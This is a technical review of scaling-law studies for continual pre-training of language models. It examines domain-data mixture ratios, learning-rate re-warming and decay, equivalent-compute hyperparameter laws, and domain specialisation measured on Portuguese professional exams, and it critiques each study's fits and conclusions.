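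The general-loss formula fails near that end of the range. When general text made up 5 percent of the mixture or less, general loss rose as training continued, but the formula predicts that it falls, or stays flat if there is no general text. The turning point was below a 10 percent general share in all six domains. The chemistry optimum, at 7.6 percent, is uncomfortably close to it. Que and colleagues call predictions below the turning point meaningless in practice, arguing that few people want such mixtures. But domain-only training is one of them, and the law can't usefully predict how much it makes a model forget.

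### A limited domain corpus

In the second use, the number of domain tokens, D_d, is fixed and general text is unlimited, so adding replay lengthens the run instead of displacing domain text. If r is the domain share, the run has D_d/r tokens in total, and the data term becomes B·r^(η+β)/D_d^β. Lowering r reduces this term but raises the dilution penalty, so the best r may be below one.

For 5 billion tokens of music and the 1.8-billion-parameter model, Que and colleagues calculated a best share of 0.732. The measured loss at that share was 0.7309, close to the predicted 0.7328 and the lowest loss among the ten shares they tried.

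This optimum conflicts with the constraint they placed on C. For the best share to be below one, C has to satisfy

γC < B(η + β)(1 + ε)^(γ+1)/D_d^β

The requirement that domain loss always falls with r at a fixed D2 sets a lower bound:

γC > Bη(1 + ε)^(γ+1)/D_min^β, with D_min = 0.131 billion tokens

Both can hold only if D_d is below D_min·(1 + β/η)^(1/β). Since η exceeds one, this bound is less than 2.72 times D_min, or about 0.36 billion tokens. For any larger domain corpus, the constrained law predicts that domain-only training is best. The fit behind the music example must have broken the constraint or used a different one.

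The measurements are inconclusive. Domain loss was 0.7391 at a domain-data share of 0.71, 0.7309 at 0.732 and 0.7339 at 0.75. This uneven pattern suggests noise of a few thousandths. Que and colleagues list no share above 0.8 for this test, so they never compared the optimum with domain-only training. The runs also differed in length, from about 6 billion tokens at a share of 0.8 to 25 billion at 0.2. If all the runs followed the standard schedule, the low-share runs had finished their learning-rate decay while the high-share runs had barely started theirs.

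The domain corpora in these experiments were large enough that the setting was not data-constrained. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that a mixture formula with no term for repetition fits its training range reasonably well but fails at high repetition. The D-CPT formula therefore probably won't find the right share of domain data for a team that plans to reuse a small corpus many times.

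### Choosing a model size

The third use is allocation. For legal text at a share of one half and a budget of 5 × 10^19 operations, the fitted law gives an optimum of 15.5 billion parameters and 0.54 billion tokens. That is 0.035 tokens per parameter, about one six-hundredth of the usual from-scratch ratio. The best model size grows as the 0.63 power of the budget, compared with 0.51 under the refitted Chinchilla law. Que and colleagues compared four models at roughly this budget:

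| Parameters | Tokens | Domain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.6 billion | 1.492 |
| 1.8 billion | 4.6 billion | 1.421 |
| 4 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.355 |
| 14 billion | 0.59 billion | 1.307 |

The 14-billion-parameter model performed best, as predicted, but simply choosing the largest model in the comparison would have given the same prediction. To confirm an optimum, the researchers would have needed to show that a larger model did worse. They used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model to filter their validation text but didn't train it for this comparison.

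There is good reason to doubt the D-CPT formula's prediction that a large model trained on very few tokens would have done worse. Like Liew and Kato's law, the formula predicts an infinite loss at D2 = 0, so it will always rule out such a model, even if the model's loss was already low. The experiment shows that the from-scratch ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a poor guide to choosing a released model, but not that the D-CPT optimum should replace it.

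### Predicting a domain from a short run

Fitting the law to each new domain takes many training runs. To avoid this, Que and colleagues proposed the Cross-Domain D-CPT Law, which adds one term, F/K^μ, for how learnable the domain is. They calculate K from a short trial run as w1/k1 + w2·k2, where k1 is the domain loss after 1,000 steps, k2 is the drop in loss over the first 5,000 steps (0.66 billion tokens), and w1 and w2 are fitted weights. They estimate that a new domain then needs about 1 percent of the usual training compute.

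They fitted this version on four domains and tested it on the other two, in all 15 combinations. The average R² was 0.989 for general loss and 0.861 for domain loss. A version of K with an additional term fitted all six domains together slightly better, but its R² dropped to 0.676 on held-out domains. This suggests that six domains are too few to choose a formula with much confidence.

K appears only in a constant, so the law assumes that every domain has the same exponents and responds to dilution in the same way. That is hard to reconcile with Barnett's experiments, where the data exponent varied almost fourfold between datasets. An R² of 0.861 doesn't contradict those results, because most of the variation is probably in the overall level of the loss (around 0.73 for music and 1.73 for chemistry), which k1 measures directly. The short trial may therefore estimate the height of a domain's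 loss curve with little compute, but not how steeply the curve falls.

### The critical mixture ratio

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, asked how much domain text a model can be trained on before its general ability suffers. They trained their own base models, with 460 million to 3.1 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. Unlike users of released models, they therefore controlled the earlier training. They then trained each model on another 20 billion tokens with various shares of finance text, keeping the learning rate constant after a short warm-up.

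In most of these runs, the general loss rose at first and later began to fall. With more finance text, it peaked later and higher. Gu and colleagues call a domain share feasible if it meets two conditions:

- The general loss ends no more than 0.05 above its starting value.
- At some point before training ends, general loss stops rising faster than 1/λ times the rate at which domain loss is falling.

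The critical mixture ratio, or CMR, is the largest feasible share. The weight λ sets how much general loss counts relative to domain loss. Gu and colleagues used values from 100 to 7,000, so large that the second condition nearly requires general loss to have peaked.

For each model size, they fitted the critical share as a·T^s + b, where T is the number of second-stage tokens divided by 0.2 billion. The published coefficients give the values below. The runs ended at 20 billion tokens, so the last two columns are extrapolations.

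| Model size | 10 billion tokens | 20 billion | 50 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 million | 16.5% | 29.8% | 51.6% | 72.1% |
| 940 million | 22.1% | 34.9% | 53.8% | 69.8% |
| 1.6 billion | 28.4% | 41.4% | 56.7% | 66.9% |
| 3.1 billion | 35.5% | 47.8% | 59.5% | 65.8% |

Longer training allows a larger domain share because the general loss has more time to recover. At 20 billion tokens, larger models can also train on a larger share of finance text, which Gu and colleagues attribute to their greater capacity. But by 100 billion tokens, the fitted curves give smaller models the larger share. The smallest model's curve passes 100 percent at about 217 billion tokens, while the largest model's never exceeds 84 percent. Either the effect of size depends on the length of training or, more likely, the curves aren't reliable far beyond the data they were fitted to.

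Capacity could explain the effect of model size, but so could overtraining. Every model had the same 200 billion tokens of general training, about 435 per parameter for the smallest and 65 for the largest. Springer and colleagues found that models with longer pre-training forget more, so the small models may have been more prone to forgetting because they were more overtrained. Separating the two explanations would require base models of different sizes with equal tokens per parameter.

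Other researchers disagree about whether a mixture chosen on a small model suits a large one. Kotha and Liang found that the benefit from replay was fairly constant across model sizes and suggest tuning the data schedule on a small model. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) reports that mixture shares found at small scale work for much larger models, though only in training from scratch. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) warns that the best ratio can change with model size, budget and data reuse. Gu and colleagues' results support this warning, but their criterion is based on recovery from forgetting, while Kotha and Liang measured performance on the target. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that their law applies to one model size at a time and can't be used to predict the critical ratio of a larger model.

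The 460-million-parameter model's critical ratio also varied by domain, at 36.7 percent for academic papers and 29.8 percent for finance. Academic papers made up about 10 percent of the general corpus and finance less, so Gu and colleagues conclude that the critical ratio is higher for domains closer to the model's earlier training data. This is plausible, but the evidence covers only two domains at one model size.

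They modelled the change in domain loss as a power of the number of tokens, T, plus a constant, and R² was above 0.995 in every case. But in 17 of the 24 fits, the exponent was within 0.001 of zero. A power that small is practically a logarithm, so in those fits the loss fell by about the same amount with each doubling of tokens, with no sign of approaching a floor. Twenty billion tokens were too few to determine a scaling exponent or an irreducible loss.

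### Domain-only training under the two laws

At a fixed number of tokens, both sets of experiments gave the lowest domain loss when all the text came from the domain. Gu and colleagues measured these losses on finance text at the end of training:

| Domain share | 460 million parameters | 3.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.539 | 1.317 |
| 50% | 1.512 | 1.297 |
| 75% | 1.484 | 1.275 |
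| 100% | 1.463 | 1.259 |

A developer who cares only about finance would therefore use no replay, unless finance text were scarce. The advice differs if general ability also matters. In Que and colleagues' example, the mix can be 92 percent chemistry, while the critical ratio for finance is 30 to 48 percent after 20 billion tokens.

Much of the gap comes from the two groups' different criteria. Que and colleagues limit only how much the general loss rises, while Gu and colleagues also require it to have started recovering. In Gu and colleagues' runs, shares of up to 75 percent domain data raised the general loss by less than 0.02, well within their tolerance of 0.05, but they rejected many of these shares because the loss had not yet started to recover. A team that could accept a small permanent loss of general ability would have no reason to stop at the critical ratio.

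The studies also use different general text. Gu and colleagues reserved part of their base models' pre-training corpus for replay, so their general loss is a fairly direct measure of forgetting. Que and colleagues measured general loss on Dolma, which may differ from Qwen's own training data. In their runs, this loss fell steadily when Dolma made up more than a tenth of the mixture. The models were presumably adapting to a new general corpus, and that improvement could hide some forgetting.

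Gu and colleagues argue that the D-CPT approach minimises domain loss and neglects this trade-off, but the first use of D-CPT sets an explicit limit on general loss. They also speculate that the critical ratio would approach 100 percent with unlimited training. Que and colleagues' runs give little support for this, since general loss kept rising over 26 billion tokens when the mixture contained at most 5 percent general text.

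### Later tests of the mixture laws

Goffinet and colleagues came closest to testing the D-CPT Law independently. Their baseline with no term for earlier training was a variant of the D-CPT formula, and it had the largest error of the four laws on French loss. It is a variant because r is the share of replay even when the formula predicts French loss. Still, the result suggests that D-CPT coefficients from one family of base models won't necessarily suit a family trained for longer, even at the same sizes.

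Work on newer models has mostly addressed a different question. *OptiMer* (2026) avoids setting a data-mixing ratio before training. It continued training Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 separately on each dataset, then merged the resulting models. It reports that merging works better than training on mixed data, but its mixtures used equal shares of each dataset, so it did not compare merging with a ratio chosen by a scaling law.

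Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law*, doubt that token count is the right variable. They used medical papers and two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and scored each text by its perplexity, which measures how badly the base model predicts it. Their law divides the data term by a factor that depends on the mean and variance of these scores. Text of moderate perplexity was the most useful. They argue that easier text is redundant and that harder text is often noise.

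The law's predictions matched held-out subsets well, but those subsets came from the same corpus as those used to fit it, so this comparison didn't test the law on larger runs or other domains. The result suggests that the D-CPT coefficients for "medicine" describe one collection of medical text. A cleaner or more varied collection could have a different curve at the same N, D2 and r.

### Data sources that change rank

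Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, measured differences between data sources directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1.2 trillion tokens, then ran second training stages of 2.1 to 75 billion tokens. In each stage, 10 percent of the text came from the source under test and the rest from the usual general mixture. They decayed the learning rate to zero in each run to avoid comparing checkpoints partway through a schedule.

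They isolated the effect of a source by subtracting the score of an equally long run on general text alone. They measured scores on medical or mathematical questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They mainly used the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to the answers, because it changes more smoothly than accuracy.

For medicine, Ostapenko and colleagues compared web pages selected by a quality filter with web text that a language model had rephrased in other styles. The rephrased text was better in short runs, but its benefit levelled off as compute increased, while the benefit of the filtered pages kept growing and overtook it. They suspect that the rephrased text was too repetitive, since it contained fewer distinct word sequences.

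Mathematics showed a similar but weaker reversal between two synthetic sources, a set of school problems with Python solutions written by GPT-3.5 and a filtered version of that set rewritten as dialogue. The original tended to do better at small budgets, but the rewritten version scaled better. Synthetic text can therefore remain useful in longer runs if it is varied enough.

These reversals make it risky to pick a source from one small trial. Ostapenko and colleagues recommend running several trials of different lengths and fitting a curve for each source. They estimate that generating 100 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model could cost $500,000 to $1 million, which would make a wrong choice expensive. But their stated assumptions about speed and price give only about $26,000, so the higher estimate holds only if generation uses the hardware very inefficiently.

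The test format also affected the ranking. Adding exam-style questions to unrelated Wikipedia articles greatly improved multiple-choice scores but had no visible effect when the model had to judge each answer as a continuation of the question. Ostapenko and colleagues therefore relied on the continuation format.

The researchers fitted each curve to at most six run lengths, mostly with one random seed, and noise in the short runs can distort the coefficients. They kept the domain share at 10 percent and didn't test whether a different share or starting checkpoint would change the rankings. A repetitive source might lose its advantage sooner at the much higher domain shares in the D-CPT and CMR experiments.

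## Laws for the whole loss curve and for the learning rate

Most of the formulas so far relate loss to the numbers of parameters and tokens but leave out the learning rate, which also affects the loss and changes during nearly every run. While the rate is high, each update overshoots a little, which keeps the loss higher than it needs to be. Lowering the rate lets the parameters settle, so the loss falls quickly near the end of a run, and raising the rate again reverses that gain. Continual pre-training usually starts from a finished model whose rate has already decayed, then raises the rate and lowers it again. Fitting a law with no term for these changes will assign their effects to another term, most often the token count.

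### Re-warming and re-decaying

The standard recipe, from Ibrahim and colleagues, is to re-warm the learning rate and then re-decay it when training continues on new data. They first trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an open and mostly English corpus, while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. They then continued training on a newer English corpus or on German web text, raising the rate back to about its old peak over the first 1 percent of steps (re-warming) and lowering it again along a cosine curve (re-decaying). Models trained this way reached a lower loss on the new text than models held at the old minimum rate or at the old peak, so both steps matter. A higher peak led to more adaptation and more forgetting. With replay added, the recipe came within 0.02 of the average loss of a model retrained from scratch on both English corpora, at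 405 million and at 10 billion parameters.

To separate the effect of re-warming from that of the new text, they also continued training the model on the Pile itself. Its loss on the Pile still rose, by up to 0.1 when the learning rate returned to its old peak and by up to 0.2 at twice that peak. When they switched to the newer English corpus, the rises were 0.35 and 0.45. Re-warming alone could therefore account for over a quarter of the early rise at the old peak. A control model kept at the low rate showed no such rise, so resetting the optimiser was not the main cause.

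### Checkpoints from the middle of a run

The D-CPT experiments used losses recorded partway through a long cosine run in place of losses from complete shorter runs, although the learning rate had not fully decayed. The missing decay raises the recorded loss, but the long run's higher learning rates up to that point can lower it, particularly on unfamiliar text. A quarter of the way through a cosine decay to zero, the learning rates add up to 1.9 times those of a complete run of that length. The recorded loss may therefore be too high or too low, and because the error changes along the run, it can distort the shape of the fitted curve.

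*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) proves, for a simplified learning problem, that error falls strictly faster with data when the learning rate decays exponentially than when it stays constant. In that setting, the schedule changes the scaling exponent as well as the level of the loss.

Results from training language models from scratch are more reassuring. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), adding a cosine decay matched to each run moved the compute-allocation exponent only from 0.6 to 0.57. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that fits using only the ends of runs rarely gave the best forecasts. Excluding the first 10 billion tokens of training helped more, cutting the error for some model families from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. But a law can forecast well with the wrong exponent,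 and continual pre-training is more vulnerable to errors from the learning-rate schedule because it often lowers the loss by no more than a change of schedule would.

One remedy is to train at a constant learning rate and branch off a short decay at each token count of interest. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) describes this procedure for weather models, with training resuming after each decay from the checkpoint saved before it. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* instead averages the parameters of the last four checkpoints. Raw checkpoints from constant-rate runs were noisier and had higher losses than decayed runs of equal length, and averaging closed most of the gap. The same additive formula fitted both kinds of measurement. On the decayed runs, it predicted the loss at held-out model sizes to within 2 percent on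 average, although its fitted floor was negative, which is impossible for a loss.

### A formula for every training step

Wang, Tissue and colleagues put the learning rate into the law itself. In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, they describe the second stage as a move between two hidden curves. One is the loss that the model would have had if general training had continued on the same schedule. The other is the loss of a model trained from scratch on the domain text. The measured loss starts on the first curve and drifts towards the second:

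L = L0 + A·(S1 + S2)^(−α) − C1·R1 − C2·R2 + B·(1 − (1 + E·S2)^(−β))

S1 and S2 are the sums of the learning rates over all steps of the general and domain stages. They replace token counts, so a step at a high rate counts for more than one at a low rate. R1 and R2 measure how much the rate has decayed in each stage. The last term, the distribution shift, is zero when the second stage begins and approaches B, which is positive for general loss and negative for domain loss. L0 is the loss floor without the shift, and E here is a fitted coefficient.

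If η_k is the learning rate at step k, the decay measure after t steps is

R = Σ_i Σ_k (η_(k−1) − η_k)·0.999^(i−k), with i from 1 to t and k from 1 to i

Each drop in the learning rate therefore lowers the loss gradually, mostly over the next one or two thousand steps, and eventually adds 1,000 times the size of the drop to R. A rise in the rate counts as a negative drop, so the formula also predicts how much re-warming raises the loss.

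Wang and colleagues trained models of 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion parameters on general web text. They then continued training on Knowledge-Pile, a collection of knowledge-rich web pages, and in some runs of the smallest model on legal text. The fitted law explained 99.4 percent of the variation in general loss and 99.9 percent in domain loss. Such high percentages are easier to reach than they seem because the fits include the steep first part of general training. They report that the law also closely predicted runs with schedules left out of the fit, but they show this in plots and give no error figure. Two modified versions of the decay term fitted about as well, so the exact form remains uncertain.

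The printed coefficients, apparently for the smallest model, imply that a full decay from the peak learning rate of 0.0002 lowers the loss by about 0.056. Ibrahim and colleagues measured loss increases of 0.1 and 0.2 in their re-warming experiment, and the same coefficients predict 0.08 and 0.16. Their model had four times the parameters and different training data, so the coefficients shouldn't transfer exactly, but the agreement suggests that the decay term describes a real effect.

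### Saturation without an interaction term

The shift term was about the same for every starting checkpoint and every model size. If that holds generally, the drop in domain loss due to the shift doesn't depend on N or D1. Longer general training can still make the second stage reduce the loss by less, through the second term of the formula. At a constant learning rate of 0.0002, 40 billion domain tokens lower that term by 0.095 after 40 billion general tokens, but by only 0.017 after 160 billion. Someone who fitted a separate power law to each base model could interpret this as a shrinking exponent. Under this law, however, the model with longer general training keeps a lower domain loss no matter how long the second stage runs.

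Liew and Kato tested a law of this family against their own saturation law and rejected it. The version they tested pools the tokens as A·(D1 + D2)^(−α) + E, and its error on code was more than 13 times that of the saturation law. But it has no distribution-shift term, so its failure is weak evidence against the formula of Wang and colleagues. A fair comparison would fit that complete formula and the saturation law to the same runs.

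An extended version of the formula accounts for replay by multiplying the shift by an exponential function of the share of domain data in the mixture. The coefficients printed for domain loss can't be right. With them, a mixture that is half domain data produces only 5 percent of the shift that domain-only training does. Reversing one sign gives 95 percent, which is far closer to what Que and colleagues measured in their mixtures.

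### How much adaptability a base model has left

Wang and colleagues use the term loss potential for the ratio of a base model's final learning rate to its peak, so a model whose rate decayed to zero has none. In their experiments, base models with more loss potential always ended with a lower domain loss.

In half of these experiments, the second stage began at the first stage's final learning rate, which then fell to zero. A model whose rate had already fully decayed could hardly learn anything in the second stage, so its poor result isn't surprising. The experiments with re-warming are more informative, and they gave the same ranking.

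The paper's explanation is that a given amount of decay lowers domain loss more in the second stage than in the first, so C2 exceeds C1. In the printed fit, the two are nearly equal, at about 0.29 and 0.285. If they were equal, decay would have the same effect in either stage, and most of the undecayed model's remaining advantage would come from its larger summed learning rate. The advice to release undecayed checkpoints doesn't depend on this explanation, and Kotha and Liang give the same advice based on other evidence.

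The best loss potential also depends on the goal. A developer who gives more weight to general loss does better with a more decayed base model. The law predicts that general loss will never return to its starting value, however long the second stage lasts, if the base model starts with a lower general loss than a model trained only on domain text would eventually reach.

### Released models with unknown histories

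Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know S1, R1 or the general corpus. Wang and colleagues substitute an open web corpus for the original one, treat S1 as another number to fit, and assume that the learning rate had decayed to zero. They tested this by training the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on legal text. They fitted the law to the early part of the run and predicted the rest, and again report a close match without an error figure.

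This forecast is useful for deciding whether to extend a run, but it doesn't test how well the law models earlier training. When S1 is large, the general-training term hardly changes during the second stage, so a wide range of S1 values would fit equally well. The forecast depends almost entirely on the shift and the new decay. It also covers only one model on one domain, and a prediction for a different base model would need a new fit.

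### Equivalent compute

A law for the whole curve can compare learning rates, but it needs training runs on the model in question. Zhou, Diao and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan tried to predict the best settings without any. In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, they convert a base model's starting loss into equivalent compute, the amount of computation that would produce the same loss from scratch on the target corpus. They first fit L = L0 + a·C^(−γ) to small models and then invert it:

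C_pre = (a/(L_init − L0))^(1/γ)

L_init is the base model's loss on the target text. The total compute, C_total = C_pre + C_cpt, determines the settings, where C_cpt is the compute planned for the second stage. This resembles effective data transferred, but counts operations instead of characters.

The small models had 100 million and 500 million active parameters. Zhou and colleagues trained them with three learning rates and three batch sizes, where batch size is the amount of text processed before each update. For each loss level, they looked for the settings that reached it with the least compute. These are their fitted laws, solved for the settings, with C standing for C_total:

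| Architecture | Best learning rate | Best batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | exp((42.14 − ln C)/0.748), so proportional to C^(−1.34) | 107.5·(ln C − 42.21) |
| Mixture of experts | exp((29.97 − ln C)/2.014), so proportional to C^(−0.50) | 238·(ln C − 43.19) |

For a dense model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on 6 trillion tokens, the equivalent compute was 7.0 × 10^20 operations, and the second stage added 2.1 × 10^21. The formulas give a learning rate of 6.2 × 10^−5 and a batch size of 771. Zhou and colleagues used 5 × 10^−5 and 768, and the model averaged 51.3 percent on a set of benchmarks. A learning rate 40 percent lower, 3 × 10^−5, did almost as well, at 51.0 percent, but a rate of 5 × 10^−4 gave only 47.6 percent. Using the formulas therefore avoided a serious mistake, though it made little difference compared with the slightly lower rate.

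Laws for training from scratch usually take model size and token count as separate inputs, as in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). The laws from Zhou and colleagues take only total compute, including an amount credited for earlier training. Zhou and colleagues distinguish their laws from those for training from scratch, but their small models appear to have started from random parameters. If so, these are from-scratch laws for a particular mixture, which was 82 percent general text, and the new element is the point on the curve at which they place an already trained model.

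The learning-rate law for dense models looks unreliable. Under it, the best rate falls by 60 percent with each doubling of compute and comes down to 5 × 10^−4, the highest rate in the search, at about 5.9 × 10^20 operations. Training a 500-million-parameter model on all 55 billion tokens would use only about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, so the law's best rate for that run is above the range tested. Either the fit relied on best rates outside that range, or the printed numbers contain an error. The researchers also regressed compute on the learning rate and then inverted the line, which exaggerates the slope whenever the points scatter.

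The ablations also don't match the printed laws. In one, Zhou and colleagues replaced equivalent compute with the full pre-training compute, for which the dense law gives a learning rate of about 10^−7. They used 2 × 10^−5, and the model scored 51.1 percent, only 0.2 points below the main result. In the other, they ignored earlier training and used a batch size of 256, where the law gives about 740. That run scored 50.4 percent. The results support taking earlier training into account, but they barely distinguish equivalent compute from the cruder measure of full pre-training compute.

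Equivalent compute also describes a base model by its starting loss alone. Two models with the same loss would get the same settings even if only one had had its learning rate decayed, although the loss-potential experiments suggest that they would adapt differently. Near the loss floor, L0, calculating C_pre from the starting loss also magnifies errors. If γ were 0.1, a 10 percent error in L_init − L0 would change C_pre by a factor of about 2.6 or more. Short trial runs remain the usual alternative. *Thomson* (2026), a project on adapting frontier models for national use, used them to choose the peak learning rate separately for each model size.

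### Which exponents could come from the schedule

Of the main results, the data exponent β in the D-CPT Law is the most vulnerable to confounding, because part of it may reflect the falling learning rate. The comparison of domain shares at equal token counts is more reliable, since the learning-rate schedule was the same at every share.

*The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) has a similar problem. It fits a power law to checkpoints at about 50, 100, 200 and 400 million tokens of company filings, then extrapolates from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to models with 32 and 70 billion. The raw loss curves were nearly flat, so even a small effect of learning-rate decay could account for much of the slope.

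Gu et al. and Seto et al. kept the learning rate constant in the second stage, which makes their checkpoints comparable. However, their exponents describe models before any learning rate decay, and a final decay might not lower the loss by the same amount at every checkpoint. Ostapenko et al. avoided this problem by decaying the rate to zero in every run.

Liew and Kato also decayed the learning rate completely, over roughly the last tenth of each run. Their interaction coefficient for code stayed at 0.004 when they started from base models whose learning rate had not yet decayed. But they tuned the peak rate once for each model size and used it for every D1. If the best rate falls as earlier training gets longer, the rate they used was furthest from the best one for the longest-trained base models, which could have slowed those models' improvement. Repeating a few of the runs with the peak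 rate tuned separately for each D1 would show how much the exponent still shrinks.

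## Domain-only against general training at equal compute

Suppose an organisation has a large web corpus and enough compute to train on it once. It could use the whole corpus, or it could keep only the pages from its own field and train on those several times with the same compute. The mixture experiments suggest that training on the domain pages would give lower domain loss, but those experiments had enough domain text to need little repetition, and few of the models had more than 4 billion parameters.

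In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) compared domain-only with general training at four model sizes. They expected specialisation to help larger models less, because those models should have room for both the specialist knowledge and the rest of the corpus.

### One pass of everything or seven passes of one field

The researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their corpus was the Portuguese part of ClueWeb 2022, a collection of pages from a commercial search engine, which came to 58 billion tokens after cleaning. They expected specialisation to have a pronounced effect because open training sets contain little Portuguese. To select pages on one field, they had GPT-4o rate a small sample from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (highly specific), then trained a small classifier on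 those ratings and ran it over the whole corpus.

Each model trained for 28,000 steps, or 58.7 billion tokens, on one of four datasets, which made sixteen runs in all:

| Dataset | Minimum rating | Unique tokens | Passes | Exam | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 3 | 8.4 billion | 7 | Brazilian bar exam | 478 |
| Medicine | 1.4 | 8.4 billion | 7 | Exam for foreign-trained doctors | 368 |
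| Accounting | 1.0 | 8.4 billion | 7 | Accountants' registration exam | 199 |
| All pages | None | 58 billion | 1 | All three | 1,045 |

(The paper's text gives 299 accounting questions, but the exams it lists have 199.)

The minimum ratings for medicine and accounting are low because the corpus had too few higher-rated pages to reach 8.4 billion tokens. Most pages scored between 0 and 1 for these fields, so a cut-off of 1.0 lets in pages that are barely about accounting. Only the legal dataset is clearly about its field, so Malaquias Junior and colleagues concentrate on it.

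The filtered datasets are subsets of the general corpus, so the general models also trained on every legal page once. Legal text made up about 14 percent of their training data. The comparison is between domain shares of r = 0.14 and r = 1, with the same number of tokens. It tests whether six more passes over the legal pages help more than one pass over the other 50 billion tokens.

### Scores on professional exams

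The score was not the loss on held-out legal text. Each model saw three worked examples, a new question and its four or five possible answers, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the letter of the right answer. The perplexity for that question is

perplexity = 1/P(correct letter)

Perplexity is 1 for a perfect model and 4 for one that guesses evenly among four letters. Malaquias Junior and colleagues chose this measure because accuracy can hide gradual improvement. It is less useful for models below 1.5 billion parameters, which did no better than chance.

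In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) report perplexity averaged over all the questions in an exam. If this is an ordinary average, as their description suggests, a few confident mistakes can dominate it. In the legal exam, a single question where the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.001 adds about 2.1 to the average. The geometric mean, which is the usual way to average perplexity, would rise by only about 1.5 percent. Models that reread the same text tend to become more confident, so the ordinary average could get worse while the number of right answers was still rising. The main results rest on this one type of measure, as the paper also points out.

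The specialised models had lower perplexity than the general ones at every size and on all three exams. The gap showed no clear trend with size on the legal exam and widened on the other two. The benefit of specialisation did not show the expected decline between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. A steady gap may even understate the benefit for larger models, because perplexity cannot fall below 1 and the same gap is a larger share of the error that remains. However, the smallest models were not far above chance, which leaves less room for a difference between the specialised and general ones.

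All the exams date from 2023 and 2024, so a corpus from 2022 cannot contain them. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, after the last exam, and its training data might include some of the questions. That would help both the general and specialised versions, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues drew a power law through each set of results,

perplexity = (N/N_c)^(−a)

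where N_c and a are fitted. Each line has two coefficients and only four points, and no model size was left out to test a prediction. The formula also has no floor. It gives a perplexity of 1 when N equals N_c and an impossible value below 1 for anything larger. The values printed for N_c are in the trillions of parameters, so this doesn't affect the models tested, but the formula can only be a local description. The researchers speak of power laws in their results but state that they do not formalise a scaling law.

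Every run had the same compute budget, but each reported score comes from the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity on the exam in question. The specialised models usually reached that checkpoint well before the end of training. A specialised model trained for all seven passes could therefore do worse than reported, and perhaps worse than a model given general training.

Choosing the checkpoint by its exam score makes every score somewhat higher than it would be on new questions. The bias is probably larger for the specialised runs, because the score of a model that peaks early and then gets worse depends on finding the peak. A general model that improves until the end would score nearly the same at its last checkpoint. A developer would need a separate set of exam questions to decide when to stop training.

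### The efficiency ratio

To measure the saving, Malaquias Junior and colleagues defined the specialised-to-general efficiency ratio,

SGER(N) = C_g(N)/C_s(N) = D_g(N)/D_s(N)

C_g is the compute the general model had used when it reached its lowest perplexity on the domain exam, and C_s is the same quantity for the specialised model. D_g and D_s are the corresponding token counts. Both models have N parameters, so the factor 6N cancels and the ratio of compute equals the ratio of tokens.

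On the legal exam, the ratio rose from 1.6 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.3 at 14 billion. They conclude that larger models get more out of each specialised token, the opposite of what they had expected. The token counts behind the two ratios suggest a different explanation:

| Parameters | Specialised minimum | Passes of legal text | Implied general minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33.6 billion tokens | 4 | about 54 billion tokens | 1.6 |
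| 14 billion | 12.6 billion tokens | 1.5 | about 54 billion tokens | 4.3 |

Multiplying the ratio by the specialised minimum gives the general minimum, which hardly differs between the two sizes and falls close to the end of the run, at 58.7 billion tokens. The general models may well have still been improving when the text ran out, in which case D_g mostly reflects the length of the run. The ratio rises entirely because larger specialised models reached their best score earlier.

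The position of each minimum is also uncertain. The specialised minima correspond to 16,000 training steps for the smallest model and 6,000 for the largest, and a general minimum at 26,000 steps reproduces both ratios. These round numbers suggest that the checkpoints were widely spaced. If they were 2,000 steps apart, the largest model's true minimum could lie between 4,000 and 8,000 steps, which would put its ratio between 3.3 and 6.5. The smallest model's ratio would lie between 1.4 and 1.9. The ratio would still rise with model size, but the size of the rise is uncertain, even before allowing for noise in an exam of 478 questions.

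More seriously, the ratio ignores how low each minimum is. A model that improved slightly in its first thousand steps and then got worse would have a very high efficiency ratio. In these experiments, the specialised minima were lower than the general ones, so each specialised model must have matched the general model's best score by the time it reached its own minimum. The real reduction in compute is therefore at least 1.6-fold for the smallest model and at least 4.3-fold for the largest.

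But the reported savings are lower bounds, and the smallest model's real saving could be far larger. It might have beaten the general model's best score after 5 billion tokens and then kept improving for almost another 30 billion. Its saving would then be about elevenfold, more than twice the reported figure for the largest model. A fairer measure would count the tokens each specialised model needed to match that score. The legal exam results are good evidence that specialised training saves compute at every size, but without that count they are not good evidence that the saving grows with size.

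### Faster learning or earlier overfitting

The 14-billion-parameter model reached its best (lowest) score after one and a half passes, while a smaller model needed four. Faster learning can't fully explain this difference, because a model that only learned faster would level off sooner and then keep scoring about as well. The larger model trained on another 46 billion tokens after its best score without beating it. Either its scores had levelled off and noise determined which checkpoint was lowest, or further training was making it worse.

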